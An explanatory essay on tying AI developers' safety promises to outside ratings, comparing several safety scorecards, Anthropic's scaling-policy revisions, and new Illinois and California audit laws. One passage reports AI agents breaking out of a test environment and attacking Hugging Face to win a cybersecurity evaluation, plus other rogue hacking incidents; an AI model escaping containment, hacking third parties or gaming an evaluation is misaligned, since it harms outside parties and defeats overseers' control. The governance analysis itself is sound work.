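# Third-Party Ratings as Triggers for AI Developers' Governance Commitments

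## What is a rating trigger, and why attach one to an AI developer's promises?

A rating trigger is a clause in a law, contract or policy that makes a duty begin, change or end when an outside body gives a certain verdict. Lenders have long used such clauses. A loan agreement may require a company to put up more collateral if a credit-rating agency lowers its grade. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have made public promises about safety, and some outside bodies now judge how those companies behave. A rating trigger could tie the promises to these judgements, so that a bad enough verdict would require a developer to act, for example by holding back its next model.

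No AI developer appears to have taken on a legal duty that depends on a published safety grade, so an invented clause has to stand in for one:

> If body R grades developer D below C, D may not release a more capable model until the grade recovers.

### The parts of the clause

We call this the C clause. R is the rater, the grade is the verdict, C is the threshold, and the ban on release is the consequence. A trigger also needs an enforcer, somebody other than D who can make D comply, such as a regulator that can fine D, a customer who can sue on a contract, or a court. The C clause names no enforcer, which is easy to miss because the sentence sounds complete without one.

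The wording also leaves other points open. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly report card on AI companies, gives each company an overall letter grade and further grades in six areas, so "grades D below C" could mean seven different things. The Institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer edition on 3 June and published in July. A clause tied to that edition would rest on conduct at least a month old, and if D improved in August, it would still have to wait for the next edition to get a new grade. If D decides whether its new model is "more capable" than the last, it keeps some control over the trigger. The word "release" also leaves D free to use the model inside the company.

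Raters also differ in what they assess. An index publisher such as the Institute compares whole companies using public documents and a questionnaire, and needs nobody's permission. An evaluator tests a model, for instance to see whether it could help a novice make a pathogen, and usually depends on the developer for access. An auditor checks conduct against written rules. For example, under Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. A licensed verifier does similar work with a government's approval, which the government can revoke. An expert panel is a group of named people who answer a set question, and it may work for one of the other bodies, as the seven specialists who set the Institute's grades do. These differences matter for the C clause, which holds back a model based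 on a grade for the company. An evaluator might find the model harmless while an index publisher marks the company down for its treatment of whistleblowers.

### If-then commitments

AI companies already make conditional promises, usually called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that if a model has capability X, the developer must either have protections Y in place or delay the model.

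His worked example concerned chemical and biological weapons. The condition, which he called a tripwire, was a model able to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction with a "substantial" chance of success, by which he meant something like more than 10 percent. He imagined a person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer whose model reached the tripwire could release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the coaching. It could store the model only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Without that security, it should neither release the model nor keep it.

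Part of the appeal was political, because people who expect such models next year can sign the same conditional promise as people who think they will never arrive. The skeptics expect the promise to require little beyond some testing. When Karnofsky wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks of roughly this kind, and sixteen companies had announced that they would produce something similar.

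Karnofsky acknowledged that testers cannot run the direct experiment, which would mean letting novices build and release a weapon. Instead, they mostly give the model an easier task, such as answering biology questions, and take failure as a sign that the tripwire is far off. Success on the easier task is much weaker evidence that the model has reached the tripwire. Karnofsky also warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run, and that the scheme would probably need qualified outside auditors and regulation.

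Like the C clause, an if-then commitment has a threshold and a consequence. Its weakness is that the developer usually judges whether the threshold has been met and enforces the consequence itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, is a good example because it sets out the procedure. Staff tested a model and wrote a report arguing that it fell well short of the danger threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, received the report and made "the ultimate determination". They also decided whether new safeguards were good enough. If the safeguards were not ready and no stopgap would do, Anthropic was to withdraw the model or delete its weights, and to pause the training of models at least as capable.

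As a precaution, this procedure required the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons, so it switched on a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3, without having established that the model needed them. A developer can therefore trigger its own commitments, but Anthropic did so when the protections were ready and, by its own account (2026), came at a reasonable cost to the business.

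The same launch showed how a developer can change the conditions of its own promise. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define Level 4, including its early-warning tests, by the time it reached Level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reported that the company had reached Level 3 with thresholds for Level 4 but without those tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Obsolete's reporter reasonably concluded that Anthropic judges its own compliance and risks only its reputation.

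On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced its policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, then defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company conceded that ruling this out had become harder and rested on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Nothing public suggests that the determination was wrong, and the company published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage anyway. But it was judging its own model on a question that had no clear answer.

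### Anthropic drops its promise to hold back

Earlier versions of the policy contained what Anthropic called a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic split that commitment into a list of what it would do regardless of its rivals and a list of what the whole industry should do. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry measures. It cited a collective action problem in which, if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

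Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay are in an appendix. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, and lasts until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level has good protections, and lasts until its own are as good. In both cases, Anthropic itself judges the evidence about its rivals.

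In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they neared their own red lines. The detail on the last three comes from one reviewer on the panel, who noted that OpenAI can now adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier framework, and that Meta had backslid. This evidence is weaker than in the Anthropic case, where anyone can compare the two texts.

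Karnofsky (2026) defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He is an interested party, having joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting, though he gave the views as his own. He argues that a threshold assumes everyone will be able to see when a model has crossed it, which he no longer expects. More than nine months after switching on its Level 3 protections, and after a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but could not show that it was low either. Longer laboratory studies do not settle the matter, because stronger models are out by the time the studies finish. He thinks a company that paused alone under this uncertainty would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

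Karnofsky also thinks the old promise could not realistically be kept. The next thresholds implied that Anthropic would need to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something equivalent. He does not believe any frontier company would do that because of such a policy.

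His remaining argument applies most directly to rating triggers. Anthropic's staff knew that declaring a model over the line could do the company extreme damage, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. His admission supports the change he wanted, which is a reason for some caution, but few people inside a developer have described the problem so openly. Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), also lists a perverse incentive not to declare that thresholds have been crossed among the company's reasons for the change. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that nobody will keep.

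Critics reply that a promise binds nobody if its maker can rewrite it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the rule, but argued that it had still broken promises people relied on. He sees what remains as statements of intent. Anthropic had told Obsolete in 2025 that it could not change the policy at will, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any revision and the board must approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold it to account. The procedure is real, but every step takes place among bodies the company created. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4.

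The old promise was also looser than many people supposed. Williams and Freund point out that, from the second version on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. Mowshowitz still thinks the change is large, because the footnote covered the case where someone else reached a dangerous threshold first, and Anthropic is now prepared to be the first to reach one.

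Hardly anyone in this dispute seems to think that Anthropic would have, or should have, paused alone because of the policy. Oliver Habryka, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but insisted that the company should answer for breaking its word. The disagreement is over whether such a promise does any good while it lasts. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's promise did some good, because it discouraged the company from releasing a model without adequate safeguards and because an actual pause would have been a credible alarm. Karnofsky thinks it distorted the company's risk assessments every day, which could be true even if Williams and Freund are right.

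If the consequences of a verdict put pressure on a company's own assessors, there are two ways to relieve it. Anthropic removed most of the consequences, whereas a rating trigger keeps them and has someone outside the company give the verdict. Still, Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Karnofsky also grants that "We can't leave this up to the companies" is true.

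The outside review that Anthropic adopted stops well short of that. Reviewers receive its Risk Reports, the assessments it publishes every three to six months, with few or no redactions, and they may publish their disagreement. They may hold no financial interest in Anthropic. But the review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, though since April 2026 the Trust must approve them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate, except that the board and the Trust must also approve when the argument relies heavily on what rivals are doing. A damning review would embarrass the company but would not oblige it to act.

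A developer may hold back without any duty to do so. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Its chief executive described the training delay as a precaution and not a response to any particular danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation on testing, auditing and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever ceased to believe that it could do so safely. That is an if-then commitment whose condition is the company's own belief. The calls for a pause that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made earlier in the year had a similar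 gap. The Future of Life Institute observed that they did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

### Three tests

A rating trigger moves the verdict outside the company, which helps only if that verdict is sound, stays sound under pressure, and has consequences.

1. Is the verdict accurate? A trigger can fire when it should not, a false alarm, or stay silent when it should fire, a miss. Under the C clause, poor paperwork might drag D's grade down and hold back a harmless model, while a developer with excellent paperwork earned a B and released a dangerous one. An outside rater also faces the ambiguous tests that defeated Anthropic's own staff, often with less access to the model.

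2. Can the rated party move the verdict without changing its conduct? The clause exists to make D behave better, so a grade that rises because D improved is a success. It fails if D can get the same rise by choosing a kinder rater, paying R, withholding awkward evidence or preparing a model for the known questions. The pressure that Karnofsky felt inside Anthropic does not vanish when the verdict moves outside. It falls on R, and it grows with the cost of a bad grade.

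3. Can anyone enforce the consequence? Somebody other than D needs the right to insist on it and a reason to use that right, and D must not be able to change the terms alone. If D can amend the C clause in the week before R publishes, it makes no difference how good the grades are.

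## Who rates AI developers now, and do the ratings agree?

Several outside bodies already publish grades or scores for AI developers. None of them designed its rating to trigger a legal duty, but anyone drafting the C clause today would have to choose one of these raters. Four ratings show the range: a broad report card, a narrow one on keeping AI systems under control, a scoring of companies' safety policies, and a scoring of their pledges to the White House.

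### How the ratings are made

The AI Safety Index is a broad report card on AI developers. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute picked nine companies, partly from a public leaderboard of model quality. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release, and sorted it into six graded areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Five of the nine companies also answered the institute's 35-question survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

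The seven specialists then graded the evidence from A to F. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each specialist graded only the areas that matched their expertise, against an absolute standard rather than against the other companies. Each also decided how much weight to give an indicator, so two specialists could reasonably grade the same evidence differently. The Institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas.

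The scale is the American grade-point system, in which an A+ is worth 4.3, a C is worth 2.0 and an F is worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9, and xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) failed. Each letter's value is the minimum score for that grade, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, which starts at 2.3, even though it is only 0.04 below a B-.

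Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that writes safety standards for frontier developers, published the narrow report card in August 2026. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, Guidelight graded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI on six priority practices from its standard on control, the ability to stop a model that resists human oversight. The practices include monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, suspending them when flagged behaviour increases, and having independent people check these arrangements. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, an op-ed from inside Guidelight, gives the highest grade as a C-plus but does not name the company that earned it.

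A third rating, published in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), covers only the written policies in which twelve companies describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, and took their 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scores 0 percent if the policy never mentions it and 100 percent if the policy fulfils it to the highest standard. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and deciding who is responsible. One researcher scored three of the groups, a second scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider".

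The scores were low. Anthropic had the highest at 34 percent, OpenAI got 33, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would reach 54 percent.

The fourth rating measures how well companies kept the eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust that the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to the 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 percent. The average was 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13.3 percent.

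### Grades for what companies publish

Most of the evidence behind these ratings comes from the companies themselves. Wang and colleagues used only such evidence, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They consider this fair because "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". That is a sensible trade-off for a public scorecard, since no company loses points over a rumour, but a trigger that relies on scores companies control fails the second test almost by definition. A company that had run an undisclosed programme against insider theft for years could gain 3.3 percentage points by describing it on a web page.

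The Safety Index uses a wider range of evidence. Its grades for current harms draw on reported incidents and on safety benchmarks maintained by outside researchers. xAI failed that area partly because of reports that its Grok chatbot had generated child sexual abuse material. In the other areas, the graders rely heavily on company documents and survey answers. The Institute cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also does not grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. That is a large gap for a rating that might be used to hold back a dangerous model, since weight security is half of what if-then commitments usually promise.

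Two of the 37 indicators make sense in an advocacy group's report card but would cause problems in any legal setting, where a developer facing a ban on its next release would challenge them. One records whether a company answered the Institute's own survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 call, organised by the Institute, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

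The companies object that these ratings measure what they say in public, not what they do. When Guidelight reported that public evidence showed few containment protocols ready for an emergency, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company has a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending its work, limiting its distribution or taking it offline, and has used that process. Guidelight had already acknowledged this limit. As Assodigitale explains, its grades do not establish that a company with no public plan has no plan.

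SaferAI also concedes this. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company with strong practices but few documents, and overrate one with detailed promises but poor follow-through. Outsiders cannot tell these companies apart without independent audits. If a low rating triggered a governance commitment, underrating a company would cause a false alarm, and overrating one would miss a real problem.

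Scores based on a company's documents don't show whether it keeps its promises. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack skills in xAI's draft framework, and the final framework, released in August, had no specific capability thresholds. Document scores can reflect that omission, but they don't measure whether a promise is any good. A company could set a threshold too high to catch anything, or promise an audit and hire a weak auditor, and still receive the points.

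The SaferAI team answers that it chose practices companies ought to document in public, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a good defense of the ratings as criticism, and it would also justify some triggers. If a company gets a low grade because it has published no containment plan, it makes sense to require it to publish one. But the consequence in the C clause is a ban on releasing a model, which requires evidence about the model or about what the company actually does with it.

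Guidelight's grades are based on disclosure, and it ranked OpenAI first even though OpenAI had the most notorious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get a high score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, linked the company's improved mark to this episode because OpenAI afterwards disclosed more about how it isolates models that misbehave. OpenAI had also paused or stopped internal work after several safety incidents, which is better evidence of a working procedure than a policy document. The op-ed in DT Next criticises Anthropic and Meta, which had their own rogue hacking incidents, for revealing far less. The ranking may well be right as a measure of public evidence on containment, but few people would want to base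 a licence to release models on it.

### Where the raters disagree

Five companies appear in at least three of the four ratings.

| Company | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Guidelight, August 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2025 | White House pledges, to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | last, with Meta | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | first, 3 out of 5 | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | in between | 20% | 76.7% (Google) |
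| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | last, with Anthropic | 21% | 66.7% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | in between | 16% | did not sign |

The Safety Index and the framework scores agree rather well. They put nine of the ten possible pairs of the five companies in the same order. The correlation between the two ratings is 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, though five companies are too few to make this figure reliable. The two raters are also not fully independent, because SaferAI supplied the Institute with the indicators and much of the evidence for the Index's safety frameworks area.

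The tenth pair is Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead because Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios and makes more detailed promises about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Institute's panel graded frameworks with SaferAI's indicators but gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Either one of the two raters has the order wrong, or the order depends on how much a rater objects to loose wording. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, according to Stelling and colleagues.

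Guidelight ranks the companies very differently from the Safety Index. Anthropic is first in the index and at the bottom of Guidelight's list, and the two ratings appeared within two months of each other. Guidelight reverses the index's order for four of the ten pairs of companies, including Meta and xAI. This explains why press accounts seem to contradict each other, though each is correct about the rating it covers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth in the Safety Index while xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. The Italian account of Guidelight's grades puts Meta at the bottom, below xAI. The Future of Life Institute's own ordering of the two has also changed. Its *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave xAI 0.75 and Meta 0.65.

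The ratings disagree partly because they cover different periods. The pledge scores stop at December 2024. The framework scores cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since replaced that version, which received the top score of 34 percent. The Institute stopped collecting evidence before the attack on Hugging Face, and Guidelight graded after it.

The scales differ even more than the rankings. Google DeepMind earns a C from the Institute, 20 percent from SaferAI and, as Google, 76.7 percent for its White House pledges. A clause triggered by any score below 50 percent would apply to all twelve companies in SaferAI's scoring and seven of the sixteen in the pledge scoring. SaferAI says its benchmark is aspirational, so a score of 34 percent should not be read like a school exam mark. The choice of rater and threshold therefore determines much of a clause's outcome in advance.

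ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance conduct, also disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six leading agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's had a correlation of 0.92.

The same study traced the disagreement to three sources. Measurement accounted for 56 percent of it, because agencies looked at the same topic in the same company and came to different conclusions. Scope, meaning that one agency considers a topic that another leaves out, accounted for 38 percent, and the weight that agencies give to shared topics accounted for only 6 percent. The study also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company overall tended to rate it higher on particular topics.

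Guidelight and the Institute seem to disagree mostly because one grades containment and the other grades nearly everything. This difference in scope is the easier problem for a trigger, because a contract can specify what the rater must assess. The dispute over Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks is harder, because the raters were assessing the same thing. Credit raters all forecast roughly the same event, a borrower failing to pay, and enough borrowers fail that anyone can check the forecasts. AI ratings can't be checked this way, because there is no agreed list of AI developers that turned out to be unsafe.

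Narrow questions do not remove the measurement problem either. In the White House scoring, two researchers separately answered the same yes-or-no questions about each company and agreed on 363 of 480 answers, or 75.6 percent. Wang and colleagues call that substantial agreement. But the average final score was 53 percent, and two people who answered yes at random at that rate would agree on about half of the answers. The researchers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

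The raters disagreed 117 times, or about seven times per company, while a single indicator separates OpenAI from Anthropic and another separates Anthropic from Google. The whole team settled every disagreement by discussion, so each company has one final score, but the order at the top is still uncertain. Much of the difficulty came from the wording of the pledges. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they make no models that generate either.

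### A score of 2.01

If the C clause used the Safety Index's overall grade, any score below 2.00 would trigger it. Google DeepMind's score of 2.01 is just above that minimum for a C.

If the panel graded the same evidence again, the score would differ a little, because the reviewers use their own weights and might judge a borderline case differently on another day. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no figure for their spread, so the size of this variation has to be assumed. If repeat scores followed a normal distribution around 2.01 with a standard deviation of 0.15, about half the distance between a C and a C+, the line would be 0.01, or 0.07 standard deviations, below the centre. About 47 percent of repeat scores would then fall below the line and trigger the clause, even with no change in the company's conduct.

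The figure hardly depends on the assumed standard deviation. It is 42 percent at 0.05 and 49 percent at 0.30, because a score almost exactly at the threshold will land on either side about equally often, however careful the panel is. OpenAI's result, at 2.28, depends on the assumption much more. It would trip the clause in about 3 percent of gradings if the standard deviation were 0.15, and in about 18 percent if it were 0.30. Anthropic would almost never trip it, and Meta almost always would. The noise therefore matters only for companies near the threshold, but in this edition they include one of the three leading developers.

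Google DeepMind would have triggered the clause if one reviewer had given it a D instead of a C in one area. That change would have lowered its overall score by at least 0.024, even if all seven reviewers had graded that area.

The result also depends on how scores are averaged and rounded. Google DeepMind's six published letters are C+, C, C, D, C- and B-. Their values average 1.95, a C-, because each letter drops the part of the score above that letter's minimum. If the Institute instead rounded scores to the nearest letter, a C would begin at 1.85, and the chance that a repeat grading would trigger the clause would fall from 47 percent to 14 percent. A clause worded "below C" that didn't specify the arithmetic would leave the hardest case undecided.

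Published ratings also contain small errors that could matter a great deal if a contract relied on them. The Institute's tables list OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C, but a paragraph in its results lists it as a C+. If a developer had committed to stay at C+ or better, it could cite the paragraph to show compliance, and its opponent could cite the tables to show a breach. Wang and colleagues report an average score for protecting model weights of 17 percent in their abstract but 22.9 percent in their results. Only the lower figure is possible if, as they also report, eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none got full marks.

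Grades are also hard to compare between editions. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between winter 2025 and summer 2026, but in that time the Institute added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use, and one reviewer joined the panel. OpenAI may have behaved worse, the new indicators may have lowered its grade, or the panel may have graded a little lower this time, and readers cannot tell which from the published grades. A company can also leave the index. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the list was drawn up, but the Institute kept it for one more edition. A developer that drops off the list has no grade for a clause to use.

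A drafter could protect companies near the line by adding a buffer, so that only a score below 1.75 triggers the clause. With a standard deviation of 0.15, Google DeepMind's chance of a false alarm would then fall from 47 percent to about 4 percent. But the buffer would also make the clause more likely to miss a developer whose conduct merits less than a C. For a developer that merits 1.90, the original line would trigger the clause in about 75 percent of gradings, and the buffered line in about 16 percent.

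## What do laws make follow from an outside assessor's finding?

Nothing currently happens if Google DeepMind scores below 2.00, so it makes no difference whether it scores 1.99 or 2.01. But legislators have begun to write outside assessors into law, the White House has collected promises about them, and the companies have drafted their own schemes.

Under these texts, an assessor's finding can have three kinds of effect. The developer may have to publish it, so that customers, journalists and prosecutors can use it. It may protect the developer in lawsuits brought by people its model has harmed. Or it may stop a release, as the C clause would. Most of the laws American states have signed so far only require or encourage assessment, and the only automatic effect they give a finding is publication.

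### Illinois: the developer must publish its audit

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's alert *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The act covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year.

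The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

The act requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The developer must follow that framework, review it every year and publish a report with each new model. The auditor states whether the developer "substantially complied" with these duties, explains any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls and signs the result. The auditor does not give a grade or have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a company could fully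 follow a framework that SaferAI scored near the bottom and still receive a clean audit.

If the audit is unfavorable, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some copies anyway, because they exempted any unredacted version that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests.

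Under the Illinois act, an unfavorable audit is not itself a violation. The act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The violations are missing documents, misleading statements, skipping the audit, failing to report a serious incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. An audit that describes how a company departed from its framework would supply most of the attorney general's case, but the state would still have to prove the breach, since nothing in the act makes the auditor's view binding on a court. The fine is also small, since $1 million is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company the act covers.

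From 1 January 2027, the act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they file a disclosure statement, which lists their owners, offices and contacts, and pay a fee. A lapse can cost $1,000 a day. Legislators were therefore willing to make operating in the state conditional, but they chose to require a filing and a fee rather than a favorable finding from the auditor.

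### California enforces the developer's own framework

Much of the Illinois act follows California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, or face a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is very similar. A large developer that breaks its published framework therefore now risks a fine as well as damage to its reputation.

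SB 53 does not require developers to undergo outside checks. An earlier version required an annual independent audit, with the results sent to the attorney general, but the legislature removed that requirement. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a staff analysis written for a July hearing, lists several other California bills that started with an audit requirement and either lost it or were vetoed. It found that the state had not yet enacted an audit requirement for AI systems.

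The analysis also suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how, more than any hostility to auditing. Committee staff drew this from the opposition to AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors that has since become law. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups had called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent", with no standard procedures or rules of conduct. The staff's reading may be generous to groups that were opposing the bill, but California's two new laws do address the lack of rules.

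### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 as something much closer to a rating trigger. The attorney general would have designated private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been an affirmative defence, meaning it would defeat the claim even if the allegations were true, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The private body would have had to decertify a model that stopped meeting its requirements, and the defence would not have covered later injuries.

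Supporters, including a group of academics and civil-society experts, argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies and that independent experts could keep standards current. The bill offered companies protection from lawsuits as the incentive to volunteer. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and expected only a handful of bodies to qualify.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the first hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), sharply criticized the protection as "near total immunity." It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Because the company would be liable only for intentional harm, it would have a reason not to look for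 problems. The staff also worried that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards, a conflict of interest that arises whenever a developer pays its assessor.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that courts already consider whether a company met a sound industry standard. If a certifier's standards were good, a careful developer could use them in its defence without any new law. The new defence would therefore matter most where the certifier's standards were too low, and victims would bear the losses from what the certifier missed.

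McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the 1 May 2025 version, in which a certificate created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The presumption protected only developers, so the car company in the example would have lost its protection, and it no longer applied once a court accepted evidence to the contrary. The presumption would probably have changed few outcomes, because the injured person already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence suit.

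By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the provisions of the version that senators were about to vote on, and none of them protects anyone in court. That version created a state commission to designate the certifiers, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs). (The analysis's paragraph on costs still mentions the presumption, apparently left over from the year before.) TechNet, a technology trade group that had opposed the bill when it offered near-immunity, now objected that it lacked "clear incentives". The objection is fair, because developers need a reward for volunteering to be assessed, and the obvious reward is legal protection, which the assessor may not deserve the power to give.

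Later versions of the bill also dropped the commission and gave its work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading report. No company has to hire an IVO. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

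Under the one sentence about lawsuits that survived, the fact that an audit took place under a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case over harm from an AI system. The sentence covers whether an audit happened, but not whether the system passed. It favours neither side, so an injured person could presumably cite an unfavourable audit just as a developer could cite a favourable one. A developer with doubts about its own model may therefore decide it is safer not to have it audited.

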